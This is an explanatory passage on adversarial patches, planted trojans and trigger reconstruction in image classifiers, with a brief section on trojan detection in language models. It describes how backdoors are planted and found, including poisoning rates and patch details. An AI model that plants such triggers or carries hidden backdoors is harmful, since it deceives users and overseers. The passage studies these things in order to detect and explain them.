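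The search in this part of the study did not use the disguise terms, so the patches could contain parts of real flies as well as the circles. The photograph of a traffic light also removes that complication.

In another test, the patches suggested that something blue would make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, and pasting in a blue object did so. Casper and colleagues also tried feature visualisation, which generates pictures that strongly activate a class without using any source images, but these pictures did not point to the blue object. The two elephants share most of their features, so a picture of the features the network associates with one class reveals little about what distinguishes it from the other.

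The effect also depends on the context. A search for patches that turn "traffic light" into "fly" produced different patches, and pasting bees into pictures of traffic lights did not reliably give "fly". Both tests combined the same two objects, so the model does not simply label every picture of a bee and a traffic light as "fly".

### How much selection the result allows

As a control, Casper and colleagues pasted ordinary pictures of the target class into other images. The network's average confidence in the target was only 0.0024, or 0.0018 when they used crops from the centre of such pictures. A small picture of the target is therefore usually not enough to make the network predict that class. However, these averages cover randomly chosen targets, most of which have nothing in common with the source image. Bees and flies are easy to confuse, and the network started with only 55 per cent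 confidence in "bee", so "fly" may already have had a substantial share of the rest.

A better control for the traffic light would be to paste unrelated objects into the same pictures of bees. This matters because the published examples are the best of many attempts. For most of the attacks, the researchers allowed up to ten natural patches, and the figures show the six images out of 50 in which the model's confidence in the target class rose most.

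Suppose pasting in an unrelated object made the model label a bee as a fly in one picture out of ten. If the pictures are independent, a given object would have a 38 per cent chance of doing this in at least six of 50 pictures, and the chance that at least one of ten objects would do so is over 99 per cent. If the rate were one picture in 50, the chance for ten objects would fall to about 0.5 per cent. Without knowing the rate for unrelated objects, we can't tell from six successful pictures how much more effective the traffic light is. The prediction still deserves some credit, because the researchers got it from the patches before they pasted anything.

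People also chose the motifs, and another person might have seen marbles or balloons in the same circles. Casper and colleagues describe this evaluation as a proof of concept.

To test the generated patches more systematically, they made 100 disguised ones, printed the ten that worked best and photographed each next to nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a toaster. Across the 90 photographs, the average confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318, so some patches worked well and others hardly at all. Printing and photographing a patch destroys very fine detail, so the successful patches must depend on coarser features, though not necessarily ones a person would name.

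### An automatic search for natural patches

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person who chooses the motif. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), looks for photographs to which the network responds much as it does to the generated patches. For each pair of classes, it works as follows:

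1. Generate 30 adversarial patches and keep the ten most effective.
2. Feed these patches, and a large collection of natural pictures, through the attacked network, a ResNet18. Record the activations of the layer just before the class scores.
3. Give more weight to the more effective patches, and to activations that are similar across the patches.
4. Find the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of any patch, measured by the angle between them. Leave out any picture for which the network ranks the target among its top ten classes.
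5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 pictures of the source class, at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the target's confidence most.

The paper gives the collection's size as 265,457 pictures, but the sources it lists add up to 245,457. A person sees only the final ten pictures and describes what they have in common.

In this procedure, unlike in the traffic light test, a motif that nobody noticed in the patch can still guide the search, because the network's activations determine which photographs count as similar. If the ten photographs share something visible, the person can name it. For example, pictures of cats changed the network's label from "envelope" to "carton", and pictures of young children changed it from "bicycle built for two" to "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute these results to biases in the dataset, and others, such as red and orange cars that produced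 "fiddler crab", to the way this network happens to represent things.

The researchers knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, and SNAFUE reproduced all of them, usually with similar objects and sometimes with new ones. The researchers then ran two larger tests. In the first, they paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. In the second, they paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, because clothing usually appears with people and a car's vision system must not overlook a pedestrian. A patch's success rate is the share of source images that receive the target label with the patch, minus the share that receive it without.

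| Measure | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that fooled the network at least once | All but one | 87 |

As a control for similar classes, the researchers ran the same screening on patches cut from pictures of the target class, and 10.4 per cent of these reached a success rate of 50 per cent. Natural patches that do not depict the target were about two thirds as likely to reach that rate. The control also shows that similar classes are much easier to confuse than the random pairs in the earlier study, where pictures of the target had almost no effect.

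The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Each pair had 300 candidates and 50 source images, or 15,000 combinations, so a single success could easily be an accident. Screening also accounts for some of the overall result. Performance improved when the researchers screened more natural pictures, but hardly changed as they varied the number of adversarial patches from 4 to 64. Screening 300 random photographs in the same way could show how much the adversarial patches contribute.

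The clothing test is the most informative about hidden motifs. The generated patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the source images, but the natural pictures with the most similar activations almost never did. Those pictures therefore lacked whatever made the patches work, which may have been a hidden motif or a visible feature that no picture in the collection contained. In either case, a researcher who named an object in one of these patches would probably have been wrong about that object's effect.

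Even successful patches can be hard to interpret. When SNAFUE's patches made the classifier label a redbone as a vizsla, another brown dog breed, the photographs in them contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and any of these might have mattered. The patches that changed the label from hippopotamus to Indian elephant showed African elephants, which the filter had failed to remove. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, later included SNAFUE in a comparison on trojans, where the true cause is known.

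### What a successful paste establishes

As with an adversarial patch, any change in the model's answer must come from the pasted image. Pasting this photograph of a traffic light onto pictures of bees like those tested is enough to make the model answer "fly". But the patch could easily hide part of the bee, since SNAFUE's patches were 100 × 100 pixels and covered 15 per cent of a 256 × 256 image. A grey square in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from covering the bee. Pasting a traffic light with its lamps painted out would show whether the coloured circles matter.

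A successful paste also does not show that the network relies on coloured circles to recognise ordinary flies, only that it is sensitive to adding them. Coloured circles and flies could be connected by accident, like stripes and wheels in the earlier example of superposition. Or photographs of flies may often have round, colourful blurs in the background, in which case the network may well rely on them.

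In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found accidental connections of this kind. They traced how each neuron affects the output through later layers, and found that its effect mostly points in a single direction. CLIP maps images and text into the same output space, so the researchers could describe that direction as a combination of a few phrases. One neuron's phrases included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

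To predict mistakes, they then looked for things that share neurons with a wrong class and had an image generator draw pictures containing them. Many of these pictures fooled CLIP. Shared neurons could also explain a link between traffic lights and flies, even if the two never appear together in the training data, but nobody has traced the neurons behind the bee example to confirm this.

Testing whether the network relies on the coloured background requires removing it from ordinary pictures of flies. If the network's confidence falls, it was using the background. If nothing changes, the traffic light revealed a weakness but not the evidence the network usually uses to recognise flies.

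### Searching over words and whole photographs

Recent methods search over words, which makes hidden motifs less likely. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to fill the blanks in a short sentence and a diffusion model to draw the result. The gradient of the classifier's score passes back through both models to determine which words to try next. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then describes what the successful pictures suggest about the classifier. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities. After each picture, one language model suggests how to change the description based on whether the score rose or fell, and another rewrites it.

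A sentence cannot specify a faint pattern of pixels, and the diffusion model that draws the picture receives no pixel-level signal from the attacked classifier. A picture can still score well by luck, so DEXTER judges a word by its average score over all the pictures drawn with it. The diffusion model may also add things the words do not mention. If it usually draws gulls above water, a high score for "gull" may come from the water. These methods find descriptions that produce high scores, but a further test is needed to establish which part of the picture produces them.

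Like SNAFUE, *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) uses real photographs, but it uses them whole. It studies vision-language models that report objects that are not there. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein adjusted the input to a diffusion model until it generated an image for which a vision-language model answered "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?", but in which a separate object detector found no leopard. They then searched billions of web images for similar photographs, kept those that caused the same mistake, and checked whether it recurred on further similar photographs.

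Across 380 kinds of object and three models, they found more than 950,000 such images in over 19,000 groups. PaliGemma, one of the models, reported a leopard when shown pictures of beads. The researchers checked a sample of the images found for PaliGemma by hand and found that 5.2 per cent contained the reported object and 7.8 per cent were ambiguous.

Unlike SNAFUE, DASH compares its search with the same pipeline without optimisation, which uses only a language model's guesses about misleading scenes. For PaliGemma, the pipeline found 99,300 images without optimisation and 221,700 with it, so optimisation contributed something that guessing did not. The mistakes were partly specific to the model. Of the images found by optimising against PaliGemma, 43 per cent also caused mistakes in one version of the model LLaVA-NeXT, but only 10 per cent did so in Llama 3.2.

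These photographs are unedited, so pasting cannot have caused the errors. The errors also show that the problem occurs on natural images, which the pasted traffic light does not show. But they don't show which part of the photograph causes the error, or what the model uses when a leopard is present.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) comes closest to testing for reliance. Its agent, a language model that can generate and edit images, proposes a feature that a vision model may rely on and tests it. For example, to test whether the model recognises teachers by their classrooms, the agent uses an image generator to make one set of pictures of teachers in classrooms and another of teachers elsewhere. If the model's scores for "teacher" do not differ enough between the sets, the agent revises its hypothesis and tries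 again, for up to ten rounds.

With this method, Li and colleagues found that CLIP gives higher scores to teachers when they are in classrooms, and that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, gives higher scores to pedestrians when they are at crosswalks. Both sets of images contain the target object, so the comparison tests how the model recognises the object, not what else it might mistake for the object. The sets may still differ in more than the background, because a generator that draws a classroom may also change the teacher's clothes or pose. Editing only the background of the same picture would be a stricter test.

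A correct finding can also be incomplete. Li and colleagues built ten models that each depended on two features. The agent identified both features in 80 per cent of cases when a model needed both at once, but in only 20 per cent when either was enough, probably because it stopped once it had found one that predicted the scores.

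## Planted triggers: checking explanations against a known answer

A photograph of a traffic light can change a network's answer from "bee" to "fly", but nobody can check whether the network is responding to the coloured circles, because nobody has a list of what it learned. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a trojan. They train a network to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears, then test whether an explanation leads people to the trigger. Casper and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in 2023, and adversarial patches were among the methods they tested.

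### Twelve known flaws

They trained an ordinary ResNet50 for two more passes through ImageNet, after tampering with a small share of the training data to plant 12 trojans of three types.

| Type | Trigger → wrong label | How often it works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar → vizsla; elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82–100% |
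| Natural object | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; donut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

For each patch trojan, the researchers pasted a small picture into one training image in 3,000 and changed the label. The patch covered about 8 per cent of the image, at a random position. They blurred its edges so that the network would not just learn to detect a sharp outline. For each style trojan, they redrew one image in 3,000 with the colours and textures of another picture. For each natural-object trojan, they left the images unedited. They used a separate detector to find photographs that already contained a fork, for example, and relabelled about one training image in 1,500 as "cicada".

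Four of the triggers work only on one class of picture. To teach the network this limit, the researchers also put green stars on pictures of other things and kept their correct labels. Anyone looking for this flaw has to find a combination, as with the bee and the traffic light.

The natural-object triggers are much less reliable than the others, probably because a fork in an ordinary photograph may be small or half hidden. They are also the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food, and this one learned to associate them with cicadas in much the same way. Its accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have shown little sign that anything was wrong.

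### Heatmaps with the trigger in view

The first experiment gave saliency tools a large advantage, because the researchers ran them on images that already contained a patch trigger. They tried 16 tools on 100 such images, using the ResNet50 and a VGG19 with the same trojans. They scored each heatmap by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The baseline was an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

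Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It covers parts of the image in turn, like the black-box test of Subramanya and colleagues. Five other tools did modestly better on average: the plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling. All six except the plain gradient work by altering the input and observing the result. The other nine gradient-based tools, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, did not beat the edge detector on average.

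The order below occlusion is uncertain. Casper and colleagues named GradientSHAP the runner-up in an earlier version of the paper, but it is not among the five in the final version.

The scoring also favours tools that mark solid areas. A heatmap that marked only a tenth of the patch's pixels would have a correlation of just 0.30, even though every marked pixel was inside the trigger. One that marked the whole patch plus an equal area around it would score 0.68. If the network recognises the smiley by its mouth, an accurate heatmap could score badly. The results are therefore better evidence that people should not expect these tools to outline a trigger than that the tools contain no information about it.

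### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A heatmap cannot mark a trigger that is missing from every available image. Security researchers had already tried to recover triggers by optimisation. The search of Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, takes each label in turn and looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

loss((1 − m) × x + m × Δ, label) + λ × (sum of the mask's values)

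over many clean images x. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The program adjusts λ so that the trigger still changes the answer on more than 99 per cent of the images. The result is a universal adversarial perturbation with an L1 penalty on its mask.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a trojan is a shortcut to its label, so that label should need an unusually small mask. Their program scores each mask by dividing the distance between its size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. It flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and scores above 2. Suppose the median size is 100 and the median distance from it is 10. Masks of size 40 and 65 then score 4.0 and 2.4, so the program flags both labels, even if only one has a trojan.

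In tests by Wang and colleagues, the method identified all six infected models and flagged none of the clean versions. In two of the infected models, it also flagged labels that had no planted trigger, 23 in one and 1 in the other. Wang and colleagues knew the planted triggers, so they could compare them with the reconstructions. The table gives the sum of each mask's values, which for a planted trigger is the number of pixels it covers.

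| Model | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four models, the trigger was a white square in a corner, and the search found a similar pattern in the same place. In the last two, the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The reconstructions for these models looked different from the planted triggers and appeared elsewhere in the image, but still worked more than 97.5 per cent of the time. They also excited the neurons most closely tied to the trojan, though only about half as strongly as the planted triggers did.

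So even when the cause is known and the search identifies the right label, the perturbation can misrepresent the trigger's appearance and location. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and because the penalty removes every pixel the attack doesn't need. The second is a familiar effect of sparse penalties.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, point out that such a search always returns something, because a deep network's loss has many local minima. In a clean model the result is a false alarm, and in an infected one it may be the wrong trigger. They introduced a new measure of a trigger's quality and added further penalties to exclude unlikely solutions. But they considered only triggers that were geometric shapes or common symbols in the corner of an image, which is a strong assumption about what a trigger looks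 like.

### Can people recognise the trigger?

Casper and colleagues tested TABOR and six other existing methods on the 12 trojans, this time without any images that contained a trigger. One of the six makes adversarial patches like those of Brown and colleagues, and another makes patches with an image generator. The other four are kinds of feature visualisation, which creates a picture that activates either the target label's output or, in the "inner" versions, ten neurons in the layer before it. The picture is either a sum of waves (Fourier) or the output of a small network that draws smooth patterns (CPPN). They also tested two new methods, SNAFUE and a version of the generated patches that retrains the generator instead of adjusting its hidden values.

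Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss. No person chose the clearest pictures or named a motif, which removes much of the selection that made the traffic light hard to judge. The researchers showed each method's images to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, given as pictures for patch and style triggers and as words for natural objects. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

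The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type. Random guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, inner, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, output, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, inner, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
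| Feature visualisation, output, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generated patches | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generated patches, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The generated patches did best of the single methods, mainly because they did well on the natural-object triggers, even though those triggers are the least reliable. The generator was trained to draw realistic objects, so its pictures are more likely than a pixel search's to look like an apple. A method seems to do well when its assumptions about pictures fit the trigger. It may also have been easier to match a picture with the word "apple" than with one of eight reference images.

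No method reliably revealed the style triggers. Most of these methods search for a patch or an object, whereas a style changes the whole image. For these four trojans, the researchers let TABOR's perturbation cover the entire image. TABOR had the highest average of any method, 27 per cent, which is still too low to be useful.

The averages combine very uneven results. For the fork trigger, 98 per cent of people answered correctly with the generated patches, but only 1 per cent did with patches from the retrained generator. For the donut, the figures were 61 and 86 per cent. Someone using one of these methods on a real model would not know whether theirs was a case where the method works well.

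Some results are also far below chance. In 26 of the 108 combinations of method and trigger, at most five people in 100 chose correctly. If everyone had guessed at random, about one combination would have scored that low. In these cases, the images must often have drawn people towards a particular wrong answer, so they were worse than no explanation.

Combining the methods did not solve this. People who saw all the images did only slightly better on average than those who saw the best single method, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the strawberry trigger, they did much worse than people who saw only the patches from the retrained generator (35 per cent compared with 69 per cent), perhaps because the other images distracted them.

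The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, but its results were a poor guide to which methods work for people. CLIP's average confidence in the correct option was highest (0.21) for the Fourier visualisations of the output, which had been useless to people, and lowest (0.06) for the generated patches, which had worked best for them.

### Naming the trigger without a list

In a follow-up competition that ended in March 2024, Yun and colleagues entered a refined version of the retrained generator, which beat the previous record of 49 per cent (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). For each patch and natural-object trigger, at least one method from the benchmark or the competition had helped people find it, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

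The competition's other task is more informative about explanation because it had no list of options. The network contained four more natural-object trojans that the 2023 study had not revealed, and entrants had to name their triggers, using any method. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, they had one guess per trigger. The table shows their answers, with each trigger's success rate in brackets.

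| Method | Spoon → lawn mower (24%) | Carrot → drum (32%) | Chair → coho salmon (18%) | Potted plant → punching bag (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Refined generator | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

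Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, although even the most reliable trigger worked less than half the time. Compared with the multiple-choice results, this is stronger evidence that a person can use a synthetic picture to say something correct about a model. However, the entrants were specialists who knew that each trigger was an ordinary object, and they seem to have known which wrong label it caused.

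The two methods that found all four triggers also had the advantage of comparing the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, which does not search for a perturbation, translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations and measures how sensitive the label "drum" is to that direction. It then looks for words to which the label is sensitive in the trojaned network but not in an ordinary ImageNet network. Yun and colleagues chose patches using differences between the two networks' predictions. For a flaw that arises in ordinary training, there is usually no otherwise similar network without the flaw to compare against.

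Boxing gloves probably push an ImageNet classifier towards "punching bag", since the two often appear together. Guessing boxing gloves counted as an error because nobody had planted that association, though the guess may correctly describe the network. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method finds the planted cause, and a low score does not show that the method's pictures misrepresent the model.

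### Triggers that nobody planted

A clean network is a useful comparison because the same searches find effective triggers there too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes running Neural Cleanse on an untampered label, "airplane", in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The reconstructed trigger worked almost perfectly, but it looked like an aeroplane, so the search had found a picture of the target class rather than a hidden flaw. The paper proposes repairing the model first, then looking for triggers that fool the original model but not the repaired one.

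Guo and colleagues had set natural triggers aside because they considered them generally weaker than planted ones and thought standard defensive training removed most of them. But Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched more broadly in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They examined 56 models downloaded from the internet, none of them known to contain a planted trojan. For each known type of trojan attack, they looked for a trigger of the same form that would change the model's answers without changing what a person sees in the picture. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing tools for detecting planted trojans found at most 65 of them.

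One of these triggers, for an ordinary VGG16, covers 0.9 per cent of the image, or about 22 × 22 pixels. It changed the network's answer to the target label on 93.82 per cent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A patch planted in another ImageNet model was larger, covering 4.6 per cent of the image. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a trigger's size and success rate whether someone planted it, even if it is unusually small.

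A trigger in a clean model is still evidence of what the model is sensitive to. Tao and colleagues attribute most of these triggers to the composition of the training data. In one text model, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90 per cent of the film reviews in two test sets. One set comes from the website Rotten Tomatoes, so the word may have been associated with reviews in the training data, but the trigger alone does not establish this.

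These triggers also complicate the user study. A search for patterns that make the model answer "bucket" can find the apple that Casper and colleagues planted, but it can also find any other pattern that leads to that label, including pictures of buckets. Several competition entries therefore penalised resemblance to the target or looked for differences from a clean model. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered Prototype Generation, found that when they simply maximised the label's score, stronger features the network had learned from ordinary photographs tended to obscure the trojan.

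### From planted flaws to ordinary ones

These methods may work less well on ordinary flaws than on planted triggers. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans as particularly strong associations, which makes them easier to find. The researchers also chose objects that most people would recognise and gave each search the target label. Someone auditing an ordinary classifier does not know whether it has a serious flaw, which of 1,000 labels the flaw affects, or whether people could name its cause.

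Having eight options to choose from also helps people answer correctly. If 47 per cent choose correctly and those who do not recognise the trigger guess at random, then only about 39 per cent recognised it. Recognising a trigger is also easier than describing it, because a few round, reddish shapes might be enough for someone to choose "apple" from a list but not to think of an apple unprompted. The test used only 12 triggers in one network, so using different objects or different wrong options could change the ranking of the methods.

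The benchmark may be too hard in one respect. Casper and colleagues assigned the target labels at random, so nothing about a cicada suggests a fork. Flaws that come from the data often connect things that appear together, which gives a person more clues. These associations can also make an explanation harder to check, because a false explanation can seem plausible too.

More recent work with planted triggers is mostly about detecting trojans rather than making them understandable to people. *DISTIL* (2025) uses a diffusion model to reconstruct triggers without clean images. It improved accuracy at telling trojaned models from clean ones by up to 7.1 per cent on BackdoorBench, a standard set of attacks, but a reconstructed trigger can help with this without resembling the planted one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a large US research programme, treats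 detection in models with natural trojans and making detected trojans understandable to people as separate research questions.

In two competitions outside image classification, entrants had to find the trigger itself. The European Space Agency's 2025 contest, described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), required entrants to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast several measurements over time. In a 2023 contest on language models, entrants received the planted outputs and had to recover the text that set them off. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best entries reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling random sentences similar to the known triggers. The searches also turned up unintended triggers, which were hard to distinguish from the planted ones.

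## What people see in adversarial images

Most experiments on how people read adversarial images give participants a list of options, as the trojan study did. The experiments address three separate questions:

1. Can a person guess which label the model gave the image?
2. Does the perturbation change what a person sees?
3. Does seeing the perturbation help a person predict what the model will do with other images?

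Only the last question tests whether a perturbation works as an explanation. Someone may correctly guess that a network labelled a golden ring "bagel" and still not know what else it would label "bagel". A perturbation might also affect how a person sees an image without the person learning anything about the model.

### Guessing the machine's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight online experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants were told that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and were asked to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns rather than altered photographs. An evolutionary algorithm had changed each pattern until AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet, classified it as an object.

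Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants matched the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often participants matched the machine on average. The table shows both measures.

| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
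| Abstract patterns, with a random wrong label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with all labels | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
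| 3D objects with a perturbed surface | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Counting the people who agree with the machine more often than chance gives a very different impression from counting the images each person matches. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the machine once on average, so two matches count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that, by this rule, 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the machine. The actual participants did better, but on average they matched only about five of the 48 images.

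In another version of the 48-label experiment, Zhou and Firestone did not mention a machine and asked people what each picture showed. Average agreement with the machine was almost the same, at 10.0 per cent. People may have been describing the pictures in both versions, rather than working out how the machine would respond. None of the 335 participants in the two versions matched the machine on at least half of the images.

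Results vary widely for perturbations of existing images. People's answers matched the machine's on 16 per cent of the digits, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing. They matched much more often on Karmon and colleagues' patches, which often looked a little like their targets. Participants also saw five photographs of each of the two candidate classes, so a shared colour or outline could have been enough to choose between them.

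These experiments show that some adversarial images contain visible clues to the model's label. Zhou and Firestone did not test perturbations that change every pixel very slightly, and they doubted that people could find such clues in them.

### A familiar object in a texture

If a network labels a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", a person who knows the label can easily see lava in the curve. But the curve would also fit the labels "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp".

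Dujmović and colleagues used this picture and nine others from the earlier study to test how much people's agreement with the machine depends on the wrong options. Everyone chose between the machine's label and three others, which were random for 100 people and named things that shared a visible feature with the picture for another 100. People chose the machine's label 49.8 per cent of the time with the random labels and 28.5 per cent with the similar ones. Chance was 25 per cent.

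The researchers chose the similar labels to be hard to reject, so 28.5 per cent is not a neutral estimate of agreement either. But the network's options included all of these labels and hundreds of others, and it still assigned its answer more than 99 per cent confidence. People could narrow the picture down to a group of objects, but they could rarely tell which label the network would assign.

People often misread adversarial images by recognising a familiar object in a texture and assuming that the network is responding to that object. Even someone who guesses the label correctly may be wrong about what produced it, since the picture may contain a hidden motif. Zhou and Firestone make a related distinction between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, but a classifier can only pick the best label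 from its list.

A test with a fixed list of answers also doesn't show how often people recognize nothing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that adds a "cannot tell" button, which helps to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

Other pictures gave people no usable clues. Dujmović and colleagues generated their own static-like images by starting from random pixels and following the gradients of two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18. They showed people three of these images and asked which one matched a given class. People agreed with each network only at chance level, and they did not do significantly better on any single image. The static in Zhou and Firestone's study came from a different algorithm and sometimes contained a faint object near the centre, so the method of generating the images matters as well as the network.

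People found images that fool many networks no easier to identify. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labeled the same way. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the other options were random, but slightly less often than chance when the other options shared visible features with the pattern.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that some perturbations are unreadable only because human eyes cannot resolve such small changes, which may be true of the faintest ones. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced both readable and unreadable pictures, and that other attacks fool networks with changes anyone can see, such as altered colours or poses.

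### The example that somebody picked

The original collection contained five patterns for each class, and Zhou and Firestone used one of the five. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to choose, for each of ten classes, the pattern that looked most like the class and the one that looked least like it. New participants then tried to guess the machine's label from four options. Their guesses matched the label far more often than chance for the patterns that looked most like their class and significantly less often than chance for those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both sets.

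One of the patterns for "penguin" resembles a penguin and another does not. Someone who saw only the first might conclude that the network has learned what penguins look like, but the second is equally good evidence about the network and suggests the opposite. The conclusion therefore depends on which of the five pictures someone sees, and researchers often choose from many more.

### Small changes that influence people

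*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the perturbations themselves affect human vision. In the first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between its true class and the attack's target. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which largely removed its effect on networks. People's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one. But perturbations this large might have caused errors just by covering details people needed to recognise the true class.

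The next three experiments, each with almost 400 people, avoided this problem. Participants looked at two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the most convincing experiment, one version was perturbed towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". People had to say which version looked more like a cat in some trials and more like a truck in others. If they had simply preferred the more distorted picture, they would have chosen the same one for either question.

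People chose the networks' preferred version slightly more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. In the cat-and-truck type of experiment, they chose it in about 56 per cent of trials, averaged over perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness steps. With only 2 steps, people chose it in 52 per cent of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it in 85.3 per cent.

Inattention could explain a little of this gap, because people who do not look properly choose at random. It can be common in online studies. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), a large study of digit recognition, excluded 154 of 400 participants for failing too many check questions. Veerabadran and colleagues also used check questions, and they attribute most of the gap to real differences between human vision and the networks.

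The effect is small but reliable, so people and networks appear to share some sensitivity to faint patterns in images. This fits the view that some perturbations contain patterns from the data rather than quirks of one network. However, most of these perturbations had to work on several networks at once, which favours shared patterns, so a perturbation made for a single network might have no effect on people.

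What people see also depends on the kind of network. People comparing a transformer's perturbations with a convolutional network's more often thought the transformer's looked like the target. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the strength of those edges. With the robustly trained networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, the researchers could choose which category people would see.

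People's responses to a perturbation don't make it an explanation of what the model relies on. If people choose the predicted answer 52 per cent of the time, the perturbation changes about one choice in 50 compared with guessing, and they may not know what caused the change. Even someone who clearly sees a cat in the altered picture has not learned which other pictures the network will call cats.

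### Predicting the network's response to new images

The best evidence on prediction comes from feature visualisations, in this case of single units inside a network. Because the search for them does not aim at a wrong label, the results are only indirect evidence about adversarial perturbations. (The trojan study tested adversarial patches directly, but asked people to recognise a trigger rather than predict the network's answers.)

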